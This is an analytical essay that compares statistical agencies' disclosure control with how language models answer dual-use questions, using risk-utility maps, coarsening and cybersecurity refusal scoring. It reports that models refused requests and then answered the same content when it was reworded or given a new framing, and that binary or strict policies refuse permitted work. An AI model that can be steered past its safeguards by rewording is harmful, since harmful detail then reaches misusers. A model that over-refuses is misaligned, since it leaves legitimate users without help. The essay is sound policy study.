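# Graded disclosure of hazardous knowledge: what statistical disclosure control can teach

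## How statistical agencies release sensitive data, and why dual-use questions pose a similar problem

Graded disclosure is a policy under which the holder of sensitive information may release part of it or a less detailed version. The alternative is binary refusal, under which the holder gives either a full answer or none. The choice matters most for hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would make serious harm easier for someone who wants to cause it. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, which means it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a nurse and somebody planning an attack might ask how a disease spreads in exactly the same words.

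People now ask language models such questions, and their developers have to decide what the models should answer. National statistical offices have faced a related problem for decades. They hold confidential records on whole populations and must publish figures drawn from those records without exposing anyone. The methods they use are called statistical disclosure control. The long history of these methods, including their failures, is a good place to find out whether partial answers work.

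### The duty to publish and the duty to protect

A statistical office collects answers from people and firms and publishes them mostly as tables of counts or totals for groups, and sometimes as microdata, which are files with one record for each respondent. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), writing largely from within the US Census Bureau, note that the distribution of seats in legislatures, business decisions, research and the planning of public services all depend on these figures. Most of these uses need detail. For example, a national unemployment count is of little help to a town council that wants to know about local unemployment.

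Detail also exposes people. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the current European manual, gives three reasons for keeping respondents' answers confidential. A United Nations principle reserves individual records for statistical use. National laws and the offices' own pledges to respondents also require confidentiality. Finally, respondents give good answers because they trust the office to keep those answers private. This last reason connects the two duties, since an office that exposes its respondents will soon have worse data to publish. The Canadian statistician Ivan Fellegi wrote in 1972 that keeping the public's trust was "literally a question of life or death" for these offices, as quoted by Shlomo (2021) in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*. At about that time, many people in the Netherlands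 objected to the collection of information about them, and the country held its last traditional census in 1971.

An office cannot escape the conflict by dropping one of its duties. If it suppressed all its data, the disclosure risk would be zero, as Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) remark in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, but nobody would have anything to use. Confidentiality laws often seem to require this. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) found that the prohibitions in American statutes were absolute. Taken literally, they would have stopped or drastically cut the flow of federal statistics, because any table reveals something, if only a probability, about everyone a reader knows to be in it. The committee concluded that the law must in practice require a very low probability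 of disclosure, and someone then has to judge how low it should be.

Many statistical offices nonetheless spent years treating data as either identifiable, which they had to guard, or de-identified, which they could publish without further concern. Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, call this a "binary divide." It made the law look clear and releases simple to review, but they argue that it rested on a false assumption, because every statistic from a confidential source adds some disclosure risk.

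### The data snooper, and why removing names is not enough

Statistical agencies worry about data snoopers, whom *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) defines as people who have legitimate access to published data but whose goals and methods conflict with the agency's mission. Typically, a snooper wants to learn about a particular respondent. The definition excludes hackers who break into the agency's computers and researchers who search the data for statistical patterns. Because snoopers use the same data as everyone else, an agency that publishes to the world cannot deny them access and has to build the protection into the figures.

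Deleting names, addresses and identity numbers is not enough to protect respondents, because a snooper can match the remaining details against other data. Suppose an office publishes a health survey as microdata, without names but with each respondent's age, sex, occupation and postcode. None of these details identifies anyone alone, but together they may, and Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call such details quasi-identifiers. The snooper gets a second list that includes names, such as a voter roll or a marketing database, and looks for people who match on the shared details. If the survey file has one 58-year-old female vet in a certain postcode, and the named list has one too, the snooper has a probable name for the record and can read the diagnosis in it. Statisticians call this kind of matching "record linkage".

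The name is only probably correct, because the survey may have missed the vet on the list and reached a different one who resembles her, whom Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call a "statistical twin". Linkage also takes work. In one test they describe, people playing the snooper spent about three person-months gathering information on 100 individuals. But Duncan and colleagues judged in 2001 that such attempts often succeeded, using cheap databases and readily available techniques, and the supply of outside data has grown a great deal since. How safe a release is depends on what the recipient already knows, which the office does not control and can only guess at.

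### What counts as disclosure

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the field's broadest definition of disclosure, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted a year later. Let *S* be the statistics that an office releases, and let *D*ₖ be the value of some characteristic, such as income, for a particular person *k*. A disclosure has taken place if *S* lets someone determine *D*ₖ more accurately than anyone could without *S*.

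This definition is broad. The characteristic *D* need not be one that the survey asked about, and *k* need not have taken part in the survey. There is no threshold, so even a tiny gain in accuracy is a disclosure. The committee accepted this definition but warned against demanding zero risk of disclosure in this sense, which would have ended a large proportion of the releases then being made. Later writers often attribute a stricter idea to Dalenius. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* credits him with the goal that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. The passage that the committee reproduced defines disclosure but does not require offices to eliminate it.

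For everyday work, agencies divide disclosure into kinds, and *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a guide for US federal agencies revised in the mid-2000s, uses three.

Identity disclosure happens when a recipient can tell whom a released record describes, as with the vet. In microdata this is usually serious in itself, because the recipient also learns whatever else the record contains about that person.

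Attribute disclosure happens when someone uses released data to learn a confidential fact about a known person, exactly or approximately. It can happen even if no individual records are released. The working paper gives an example of a table that counts benefit recipients by county and monthly payment. County D has only two recipients, both in the $40 to $59 column, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there draws the benefit can tell the payment to within $20. The rules of the Social Security Administration, which pays such benefits, forbade tables that would place a person's benefit within a $50 interval, so the agency could not have published this one.

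Inferential disclosure happens when released data show a statistical relationship strong enough for a recipient to estimate a fact about someone with high confidence. If a survey shows that income is strongly correlated with the price people paid for their homes, and those prices are public, a stranger can estimate a homeowner's income.

Agencies worry much less about disclosure through inference than about disclosure of identity or attributes. The working paper argues that helping people infer relationships is a main purpose of statistics, and that agencies would publish very little if they counted every inference as a disclosure. A pattern that holds for a population also often predicts individuals badly. Jarmin and colleagues likewise hold that a general inference does not breach confidentiality, though they grant that such inferences can do harm.

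The line between attribute and inferential disclosure is blurry, though. In one table from the 1978 report, 28 of a county's 30 beneficiaries are black, so a guess that any one of them is black would be right with a probability of 0.93. If all 30 had been black, the table would have disclosed each person's race exactly. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call the distinction false, arguing that every disclosure of this sort involves some error, and the European handbook lists only identity and attribute disclosure. Inferential disclosure is still a useful third category here, because it is the kind that agencies have decided, for good reasons of their own, to allow.

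### Four ways to hold something back

An agency with a risky table or file has four broad responses, and county D can illustrate them all.

Suppression leaves a value out altogether. The agency would blank county D's figures and enough others that nobody could recover county D's by subtracting from the totals.

Coarsening replaces exact values with broader categories. If the agency merged county D with adjacent county C, the table would show 57 recipients with payments from $20 to $99, and the nosy neighbour would learn much less.

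Perturbation changes the values before publication, for example by adding random noise to the counts or swapping details between records. The table keeps the same rows and columns, but some of its numbers are deliberately wrong.

Restricted access leaves the data detailed and limits who may see them. Researchers might sign a licence with legal penalties, or work in a secure room where staff check every result before it leaves.

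Agencies often combine these methods. Each has drawbacks for legitimate users, and agencies can compare the options on a risk-utility map, a chart that plots each possible release by its disclosure risk and its usefulness.

### Dual-use questions and the refusal boundary

Developers of language models faced their version of the problem later, and at first they used a binary rule. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, OpenAI, trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the request and what it suggested about the user's intent. The company's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required a model to refuse requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues think this approach was appropriate for early models such as the first release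 of GPT-4 in 2023, and it does work against people who state their harmful intent openly.

Training a model to either answer in full or refuse works badly for dual-use questions. Yuan and colleagues class a request as dual-use if it seems legitimate but could be harmful depending on the operational detail in the answer. The wording of such a request is weak evidence about the person asking. As an example, they gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for exactly the same technical information about setting off a pyrotechnic material, one worded slightly more suspiciously than the other. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the suspicious one. This approach favours a malicious user who words a request carefully over an honest one who does not. It also forces policy writers to either forbid a whole sensitive field, such as virology, or accept that some dangerous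 detail will get out.

One pair of requests can illustrate the difficulty but can't measure it, and the account covers only one company's models. OpenAI has since moved to safe-completion training, which focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the question. But any system that serves the public and has to guess at users' intentions will face the same difficulty.

A language model developer faces a problem close to the statistical office's. Like a data snooper, a malicious user who types an ordinary question into a chatbot has legitimate access but the wrong purpose. Refusing everyone removes both the risk and the value of answering. Sorting requests into safe and unsafe also resembles the divide between de-identified and identifiable data that Abowd and Hawes criticise. Over the past fifty years, most statistical agencies have moved some way from that divide towards managing risk as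 a matter of degree. Under graded disclosure, language models would also treat the risk of answering as a matter of degree.

### Five premises

Whether the move makes sense depends on five premises, which the following sections test. A magic trick serves as a harmless example to explain each one. A woman steps into a cabinet on stage, and a second later she seems to appear at the back of the theatre. The secret is that she has a twin. A psychology student wants to know why audiences fall for the trick, and a rival magician wants to steal it. The magician gives a graded answer when asked how it works: the audience makes an assumption early on and never checks it.

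1. It is possible to separate the harmful part of an answer from the useful part. The remark about assumptions has to be worth something to the student without the twins.

2. It is possible to measure risk and utility well enough to choose between releases. The magician needs some idea of how much each possible hint would help the student and how much it would help the rival.

3. Nobody can infer what the answer withholds from what it releases, alone or combined with other releases. The hint must not lead to the twins, even for a rival who has also read the magician's old interviews and knows the trade.

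4. The act of withholding does not give the secret away. Suppose the rival asks about trapdoors, then mirrors, then twins, and the magician cheerfully denies the first two and declines to discuss the third.

5. Protection designed for facts about individuals also works for general knowledge. A benefit payment in county D is a fact about one person, and the agency that holds the record can decide how much of it to show. The twin trick would work for any pair of twins, and a rival could think of it without ever having heard of the magician.

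## Measuring risk against usefulness

To show that a partial answer can do better than a full answer or a refusal, we need a way to score all three. Duncan and colleagues proposed one for statistical releases in 2001, called the risk-utility map. The agency scores each release it is considering on disclosure risk *R*, which is how much the release would help a data snooper, and utility *U*, which is how much it would help legitimate users. It then plots the releases with utility on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis. Most protection methods have an adjustable setting, such as the amount of random noise, and varying that setting traces a curve on the map. The agency wants a release as far to the right and as low as possible.

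The agency has to choose its own measures of *R* and *U*, because the map does not specify how to calculate them. The measures have to suit its data, its users and the snoopers it fears, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

### A worked example with random noise

Suppose an agency asks *n* people for their income. The incomes have a variance of σ², which measures how much they differ from one another. Before publishing the incomes, the agency adds a random amount to each. These amounts average zero and have a variance of λ², so a larger λ² means heavier masking.

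An honest user wants to know the average income in the population and estimates it by averaging the published values. These vary both because people's incomes differ and because of the noise, so each has a variance of σ² + λ². Averaging *n* of them divides the variance by *n*, which makes the user's expected squared error (σ² + λ²)/*n*. Duncan and colleagues define utility as the reciprocal of that error:

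*U* = *n*/(σ² + λ²)

The snooper wants to know one person's income. Suppose the snooper has worked out which record is the target's and takes the income in it at face value. The guess is then wrong by exactly the noise in that record, so its expected squared error is λ². The disclosure risk is the reciprocal of the snooper's error:

*R* = 1/λ²

If the agency adds no noise, the risk is infinite, because the snooper reads off the exact income.

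Duncan and colleagues work this through for 200 people and a variance of 1. Without noise, the utility would be 200. If the agency tolerates a risk of at most 5, it needs a λ² of at least 0.20. They use 0.21, which keeps the risk just under 5 and leaves a utility of 200/1.21, or about 165. This is a good trade-off because the honest user's typical error grows by only 10%, while the snooper, who would have been exactly right without noise, is now typically wrong by almost half a standard deviation.

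Adding noise is a good tradeoff here because the honest user and the snooper want different things. The honest user averages 200 records, so most of the noise cancels out, while the snooper wants a single record, which stays noisy. With hazardous knowledge, their needs may not differ in this way. If an honest person and a malicious one need the same fact, making it less precise hinders both.

The result also depends heavily on what the snooper knows. A snooper who cannot tell which record is the target's can do no better than guess the file's average income. For a typical target, the risk is then just under 1 even without noise, so the agency could publish the true incomes and keep the full utility of 200. The agency has to choose between these releases without knowing how much the snooper knows.

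Duncan and colleagues got an even more awkward result when they simulated adding noise to real household incomes, those of part-time private school teachers in a US survey of 1994–95. The incomes ran from $2,000 to $95,200, and any masked income below zero became zero. The ceiling on risk required a snooper's typical error to be at least $5,000. Moderate noise was enough against a snooper who knew that the target had the highest income in the file, and the file kept 89% of its utility. No amount of noise was enough against a snooper who knew that the target had the lowest income, because that snooper could guess the lowest published income, which is never below zero and so never more than $2,000 too low.

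### The housing survey

Duncan and colleagues drew another map from an experiment by the statisticians Kim and Winkler on a 1993 US housing survey. Kim and Winkler picked out 771 records with unusual combinations of characteristics from a file of 64,998, added noise to the whole file, and then tried to find the 771 among the masked records. Here the risk is the share of the 771 that they matched correctly. The utility is 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the data, so a file without noise would score 1.

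As the noise (λ²) rose from a negligible 0.005 to 0.23 and then to 9, utility fell from nearly 1 to 0.81 and then to 0.1. But the share of records that Kim and Winkler matched stayed between about 10% and 17%. The heaviest noise ruined the file for estimating averages and still left at least a tenth of the unusual households exposed. Duncan and colleagues concluded that there was little point in raising λ² above about 0.2 for these data.

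The experiment gave the snooper two advantages. The snooper had the original file to match against, which is better than almost anything a real snooper could get, and the targets were unusual, so they were presumably easier to find than ordinary households. But the experiment tried only one method of matching. Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US Census Bureau, warn in *Towards a Principled Discussion of a Disclosure Avoidance Framework* that a low success rate in a simulated attack is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. It shows only that the release resisted that attack, under the agency's assumptions, at the time of the test.

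### What it takes to beat both answering and refusing

Binary refusal allows only two points on the map. A refusal is at the bottom left, with no utility and, if nothing leaks, no risk, while a full answer is at the top right.

A graded release lies between a refusal and a full answer in both risk and utility. It will almost never be less risky than a refusal or more useful than a full answer, so "better than both" cannot mean better on both scales.

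When there is a limit on risk, as in the noise example, a graded release is better than either full release or no release if the full release would exceed the limit, the graded one stays within it, and the graded one is of some use.

If risk below the ceiling still matters, a graded release must pass a harder test. Let *k* be the utility the agency would give up to avoid one unit of risk. Each release is then worth its utility minus *k* times its risk, and a refusal is worth zero. If the full release has utility *U* and risk *R*, and the graded release has utility *u* and risk *r*, the graded release beats refusal when *k* is less than *u*/*r*. It beats the full release when *k* is more than (*U* − *u*)/(*R* − *r*). Some value of *k* can satisfy both conditions only if the graded release lies below the straight line between refusal and the full release on the map.

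Some invented numbers for the twin trick illustrate this. The full explanation has a utility of 10 to the psychology student and a risk of 10 from the rival magician. The hint about an unchecked assumption has a utility of 6 and a risk of 2, so it is the best choice for any magician whose *k* is between 0.5 and 3. A magician who cares less about the rival should explain everything, and one who cares more should say nothing. Remarking that the woman's sister travels with the show might have a utility of 1 and a risk of 9. That would be better than refusing only if *k* were below 1/9, and better than the full explanation only if *k* were above 9, so it is never the best choice.

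The straight line shows the average result of giving a full answer to some people, chosen at random, and refusing the rest. A magician who told everything to a random six people in ten and nothing to the others would provide an average utility of 6 at an average risk of 6. The hint provides the same utility at a third of the risk. A partial answer above the line is worse than choosing at random between answering and refusing. The housing file with the heaviest noise, for example, had a utility of 0.1 and a risk of at least 10%. If the agency had published the most lightly masked file with a probability of one in ten, and otherwise nothing, the average utility would have been the same and the average risk less than 2%.

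A binary policy does not have to choose at random which requests to answer and which to refuse. A developer who could tell honest users from malicious ones would answer the honest ones in full, and no partial answer could do as well. But wording is weak evidence of intent, so real sorting probably does only somewhat better than chance, and a graded answer has to do at least as well as that sorting.

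### A guide to thinking, but not to acting

Statisticians soon tried to choose releases by calculation. In *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem*, Gomatam, Karr and Sanil (2004) used measures of risk and utility to select one release from a large set of candidates, which differed in how many records the agency swapped and which details it exchanged.

Alan Karr later co-wrote a critique of the whole approach, *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation*. In it, Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011) argue that weighing risk against utility is a powerful guide to how agencies should think about disclosure, but falls short in essential ways as a basis for action. They base their case on tables, the weights that surveys attach to respondents, and transparency about methods.

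Transparency is already a problem in the noise example. If the agency announces how much noise it added, honest users can allow for it in their analysis, but so can some snoopers. The file may then become both more useful and riskier, even though its data have not changed.

In a companion paper, *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality*, Cox shows how easily a standard measure of risk in tables goes wrong. Many agencies treat a count as risky if it is above zero but below some threshold, such as 5. Suppose a table covers 100 people in a district, of whom 90 share some trait, and no other count is between 1 and 4. The rule flags nothing, yet anyone who knows that a neighbour is among the 100 can infer that the neighbour has the trait, with a 0.9 probability of being right. If only 2 of the 100 had the trait, the rule would flag the count, even though the same inference would have only a 0.02 probability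 of being right. Cox explains that small counts are a fair measure of risk if the snooper is trying to identify anyone at all, but a poor one if the snooper has a particular person in mind.

The journal printed the critique with four replies and a rejoinder. *Lawrence Cox, Alan Karr and Satkartar Kinney Publish paper* (Nunnelly, 2011), a notice from the institute where Cox worked, lists the respondents as Josep Domingo-Ferrer, Christine O'Keefe, Natalie Shlomo and George Duncan, who had helped to invent the map. The matter was still unsettled five years later, when O'Keefe (2016) gave a talk on newer ways of giving researchers access, *Measuring risk and utility in remote analysis and online data centres*, and used its subtitle to ask why the problem had not already been solved.

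Measurement sometimes works. Cox reports that one way of rounding the counts in tables did best on data quality and was also "perfect from a disclosure risk standpoint". Even with good measures, someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

Cox, Karr and Kinney are right that we cannot make that decision from a map alone, but we can still use one to identify a bad option. Even without an exact ceiling or value of *k*, we can see that the heaviest noise was a mistake for the housing file.

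### Measuring the risk of a hazardous answer

Jarmin and colleagues listed the requirements for a good measure of disclosure risk and concluded that no measure can meet them all. Several of these requirements also apply to measuring the risk of hazardous answers.

A sound measure should assign almost no risk to a release from which people learn nothing. A measure of the total chance that the snooper succeeds can fail this test. If a rival magician already had a 40% chance of working out the trick, that chance is still 40% after a useless hint, and none of it should be attributed to the hint. Like Dalenius's definition of disclosure, the measure has to capture how much the release changes the snooper's chance.

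It should also allow for attackers who know different things. Jarmin and colleagues imagine an agency that considers only a company like Amazon, which already knows the names, addresses and purchases of much of the population. The agency might conclude that publishing such details adds no risk because the data are "already out there", and so expose people to attackers who don't already have them.

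The agency should also be able to work out how far off the measure would be if its assumptions were wrong. The measure should not rely on staff being better than real attackers at finding ways in. Finally, the agency should be able to add up the risks of separate releases.

These requirements are harder to meet for hazardous answers, mainly because nobody knows what the misusers can do. Duncan and colleagues advise an agency with many possible snoopers to "protect against the worst". But the most expert misuser is often not the worst case, because an expert may gain nothing from the answer. A novice may gain nothing either, because they lack the skill to use it. The person who gains most is probably in the middle, able to use the missing piece but not to find it alone. A developer who sees only a typed question cannot tell how many such people are asking, or which piece they lack.

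Serious misuse is also rare, which makes its rate hard to estimate from experience. Kim and Winkler could try 771 matches and count how many were correct. But if one in every million people who receive a certain answer would use it to cause a disaster, a developer who had given the answer 100,000 times would most likely have seen no disaster. The same would be true if the rate were one in ten million, so the developer could not tell from this record which rate was correct, even though the risk differs by a factor of ten.

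The harm from hazardous knowledge also has no natural upper limit, which makes it hard to weigh against usefulness. Domingo Ferrer, in *Information-theoretic risk and utility measures for microdata*, describes a similar problem with measures of lost information, which are awkward to combine with measures of disclosure risk when they can grow without limit. A developer who scores risk by the worst imaginable outcome will refuse nearly everything, because with enough imagination almost any fact can play a part in a catastrophe. If the developer uses the average outcome instead, the rare disaster that motivated the policy may barely affect the score.

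Utility is hard to measure as well, because one number has to stand for many users. Jarmin and colleagues call it unrealistic to express the social benefits of a census as a single number. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau consulted users and developed a set of measures instead. *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004) showed that the same noise can affect two users very differently. Suppose a researcher wants to know how steeply spending rises with income. If the agency adds noise to both variables in a way that preserves the relationship between them, the estimate is unaffected. If it adds noise only to income, the estimated slope is divided by 1 + λ². With a λ² of 0.21, the researcher would find only 83% of the true effect.

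A partial answer to a dual-use question will likewise be more useful to some people than to others. A nurse who asks how a disease spreads may need only the precautions, while a student writing an essay may want the mechanism. Leaving out the mechanism could make the answer useless to the student but no less useful to the nurse.

### Scoring cybersecurity requests

The most detailed attempt at this kind of scoring for language models concerns cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same skills. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of them from the security company Irregular, wanted a basis for refusals that did not depend on users' stated intentions. They had found that three leading models would refuse a request and then carry out exactly the same actions when the request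 had a different introduction.

Security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them on their technical content alone. They then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the scales until they could find no other obvious pairs. They ended up with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the experts judge | Lowest and highest category |
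|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack a full answer would carry out | None; nearly all of it |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were malicious | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer displays | That of a non-expert; that of someone with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible; essential |
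| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Almost never; routinely |

The scheme resembles a risk-utility map in which each axis combines several factors. Contribution and complexity indicate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and offensive risk covers the harm a successful attack would do. Defensive benefit and frequency indicate how much the answer benefits users overall. Complexity also affects the benefit, because a sophisticated answer can help defenders who lack the expertise.

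The dimensions can separate requests that older schemes group together. In one example, two users ask how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a particular network device. Three standard classifications of attacks treat these requests as identical. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and much more common among legitimate users, which seems reasonable. However, they describe the Windows request as having meaningful defensive relevance but rate its defensive benefit as negligible, so even careful raters can find the categories hard to apply consistently.

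Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings combine expert judgements and are not objective measurements. The experts mostly agreed on how much an answer would contribute to an attack, but disagreed on whether one task required one to three years' experience or three to ten. Ratings of how often legitimate users make a request were highly subjective because each expert relied on personal experience. Linder and colleagues suggest using real data instead. The number of categories is also a choice. The paper uses four or five for each dimension, while Irregular's own summary, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, describes three.

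How to treat rare disasters is also a judgement. Linder and colleagues accept that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. When one answer might contribute to several attacks, they suggest that a developer could average the attacks' scores or use the worst one. They do not say which to use, although the choice could determine whether the model answers.

They also assess harm for a single answer but add up benefits over all users, reasoning that many defenders share the benefits while a few capable attackers do most of the damage. That may be a sensible way to think about a request, but it doesn't produce two numbers that you could subtract from each other.

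The final decision depends on the thresholds a developer sets, and Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies without recommending any. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse a request to review a network's settings and suggest how to make them more secure, because the experts had rated the offensive risk as medium, even though they thought a full answer would contribute nothing to an attack and would bring significant benefits. The other two policies would allow the request. Linder and colleagues say that the strictest policy would certainly refuse too much, but they do not test whether any of the three would prevent attacks.

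Because the ratings are ordered categories, a developer cannot use them to calculate *k* or to tell whether a significant benefit outweighs a medium risk. A developer can still use them to enforce a ceiling, or to reject one answer in favour of another that is both safer and more useful, and that may be most of what graded disclosure requires.

The larger gap is that the framework rates requests as if the model will comply in full, whereas a map needs a score for each possible answer. Linder and colleagues mention partial answers only as a future extension, but their examples suggest how this might work. They rate a request to check code for common security flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, and a request to find the flaws and write programs that exploit them as a meaningful one. A model that received the second request could check the code and leave out the exploits. That would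 give a defender a list of flaws to fix and leave an attacker with most of the work still to do. But some defenders need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and someone would still have to judge how much they lose without one.

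## Coarsening: when less detail removes more danger than value

A partial answer falls below the straight line on the risk-utility map only if it leaves out detail that a misuser needs and a legitimate user can spare. Agencies often try to do this by coarsening, which replaces exact values with broader categories, or specifics with general statements. For example, an agency can publish how many people earn between $60,000 and $65,000 instead of listing their incomes. Duncan and colleagues describe coarsening as easy to interpret and carry out, but they point out that coarsening gender removes it entirely. Gender, like some other details, has no broader category to replace it.

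### Age bands, top codes and minimum populations

The U.S. Census Bureau's plan for its public microdata from the 2000 census used most of the common forms of coarsening. The files would give ages in single years up to 89 and put everyone 90 or older into one group. Merging all values above a cutoff is called top-coding. An exact age of 107 could easily identify someone, and few researchers need to distinguish 107 from 106.

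The bureau also top-coded high incomes by replacing each one above a limit with the average of all such incomes in the same state. If three people in a state are above the limit, with incomes of $400,000, $500,000 and $900,000, the file shows $600,000 for each. An economist can still add up the state's incomes and get the right total, but a snooper can't read off what the richest person earns. The averaging also makes the file useless for studying inequality among the rich. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2023 PUMS top bottom coded values* gives the same rule for a more recent survey.

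Categories and places had minimum sizes. In the file with the most geographic detail, an ancestry or occupation had to include at least 10,000 people nationally to appear under its own name. Some users, concerned about confidentiality, had proposed 25,000. Each area in that file had to contain at least 100,000 people. The bureau had set this minimum at 250,000 in 1970 and lowered it for the 1980 census partly because users complained.

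Medical records follow a looser rule, set out in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. A hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes names and a list of other details, merges all ages of 90 and over into one group, and gives no location more precise than the state. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The census minimum is five times as high, although a medical record is usually more sensitive than a census form. These thresholds seem to come as much from custom and bargaining as from any calculation of risk.

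The bureau could not offer fine geography and fine personal detail together, so it planned two files. One covered 1% of the population and kept about as much personal detail as the 1990 files, but each of its areas had at least 400,000 people. The other covered 5% and had areas as small as 100,000 people, but it merged more of the personal categories. A researcher interested in a rare occupation could use the 1% file, and a city planner could use the 5% file.

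Merging people into a group does not protect them if they all share the sensitive fact. Jarmin and colleagues imagine a data release that implies that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postcode have cancer. Making the group larger would help only if it added people who do not have cancer.

### Why a coarser answer is never worth more

Coarsening can only reduce the value of information, for honest users and misusers alike. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the mid-20th century.

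Suppose the truth is *θ*, and a person receives a signal *x* with probability σ(*x*|*θ*). Someone now coarsens the signal. They look at *x*, without knowing anything more about *θ*, and replace it with *y* according to a fixed rule *K*(*y*|*x*), which may involve chance. The person who receives *y* instead faces these probabilities:

σ′(*y*|*θ*) = Σₓ *K*(*y*|*x*) σ(*x*|*θ*)

Statisticians call σ′ a garbling of σ. Broadening categories and adding random noise are both kinds of garbling. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a person who makes the best use of the signal can expect to do at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever they are trying to decide and whatever they believed beforehand.

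Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give a short argument for this in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Anyone who has *x* can apply the rule *K* to get *y*, and then do whatever they would have done with *y*. So the detailed signal is at least as useful to them as the coarse one.

The converse is much harder to prove. If everyone would do at least as well with one signal as with another, whatever their aims, then the second signal is a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for cases with two possible truths. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

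The converse matters for graded disclosure because a developer can usually write several partial answers, none of which is a garbling of another. Some people will then do better with one answer and some with another, which is why *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ranking as a partial order. Which of two such answers is more useful, or more dangerous, depends on what the recipient wants to do.

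The theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of every detail, but a nurse in a hurry may do better with three lines than with thirty pages. It also assumes that nobody reacts to what the reader knows. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives a counterexample in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve in time, which may persuade the other to give way.

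Finally, the theorem covers a signal that someone garbles after it exists, but Rauh and colleagues show that blurring the facts before anyone produces the signal can make it more valuable to some people. In a story that fits their numbers, a café is closed on 3/8 of evenings, serves soup on 3/8 and serves curry on 1/4. A lamp in the window is always green when the café is closed, always red on curry nights, and red on two in three soup nights. A customer who has to choose a soup or curry voucher before going in can eat on at most 3/8 of evenings. If the person who works the lamp can't tell closed evenings from soup evenings, and shows red on one in three of either, soup nights are mostly green and curry nights are still red, so the customer can eat on half of all evenings. By the same logic, a developer can be sure that no misuser gains when it trims a finished answer, but not when it has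 a model answer from a vaguer picture of the facts.

### A secret number from 1 to 8

Coarsening never helps anyone who uses information well, so the case for it depends on who loses most. Suppose a secret number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The holder can say nothing, reveal the number, or say only whether it is in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8). Each recipient gets one guess at what they need, with the following chances of being right.

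| What the recipient needs | No answer | The half only | The exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| The exact number | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |

Coarsening works very well if the honest user needs to know only which half of the range the number is in, and the misuser needs the exact number. The coarse answer raises the honest user's chance of being right from 1/2 to 1, as the full answer would, but raises the misuser's only from 1/8 to 1/4. If risk is the increase in the misuser's chance, the coarse answer has a risk of 1/8 and the full answer 7/8, so the holder provides the whole benefit at a seventh of the risk.

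If both want the exact number, coarsening affects them equally. Learning the half raises each person's chance by 1/8, and learning the full answer raises it by 7/8. The holder could get the same average result by giving the full answer to one person in seven, chosen at random, and refusing the rest. On the map, the coarse answer is therefore on the straight line.

Coarsening gives no protection if the misuser needs only the coarse answer. If the honest user needs the exact number, it also removes most of the answer's value, so it does more harm than good.

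The choice of which detail to remove also matters. Suppose the holder says whether the number is odd or even. This removes as much detail as giving the half does, and it carries the same risk, since the misuser's chance of guessing the exact number again rises from 1/8 to 1/4. But it has no utility, because it doesn't help the honest user work out which half the number is in.

So far the misuser has had only one guess. If the number opens a lock that allows repeated attempts, a misuser who tries the numbers in turn needs 4.5 attempts on average if told nothing, and 2.5 if told which half the number is in. A misuser who knows the half and has time for four attempts is certain to get in. Coarsening therefore protects a secret much better when wrong guesses are slow or risky.

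The misuser may also know something already. If they have narrowed the number down to 2 or 7, learning which half of the range it is in raises their chance of guessing it correctly from 1/2 to 1, so the coarse answer is as useful to them as the exact one.

### Coarse data and a well-informed snooper

Mobile phone records show how much this background knowledge matters. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied the calls of 4.57 million phone users in Shenzhen, China, over 34 days. Each record gave the time of a call and the mast that handled it. They coarsened the locations by merging masts that fell in the same grid square, with squares up to 2.8 km wide. They then worked out how many people had the only record matching what a snooper might know about them.

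| What the snooper knows | Unique in the original data | Unique with 2.8 km squares |
|---|---|---|
| The person's two most visited places | 17% | 1% |
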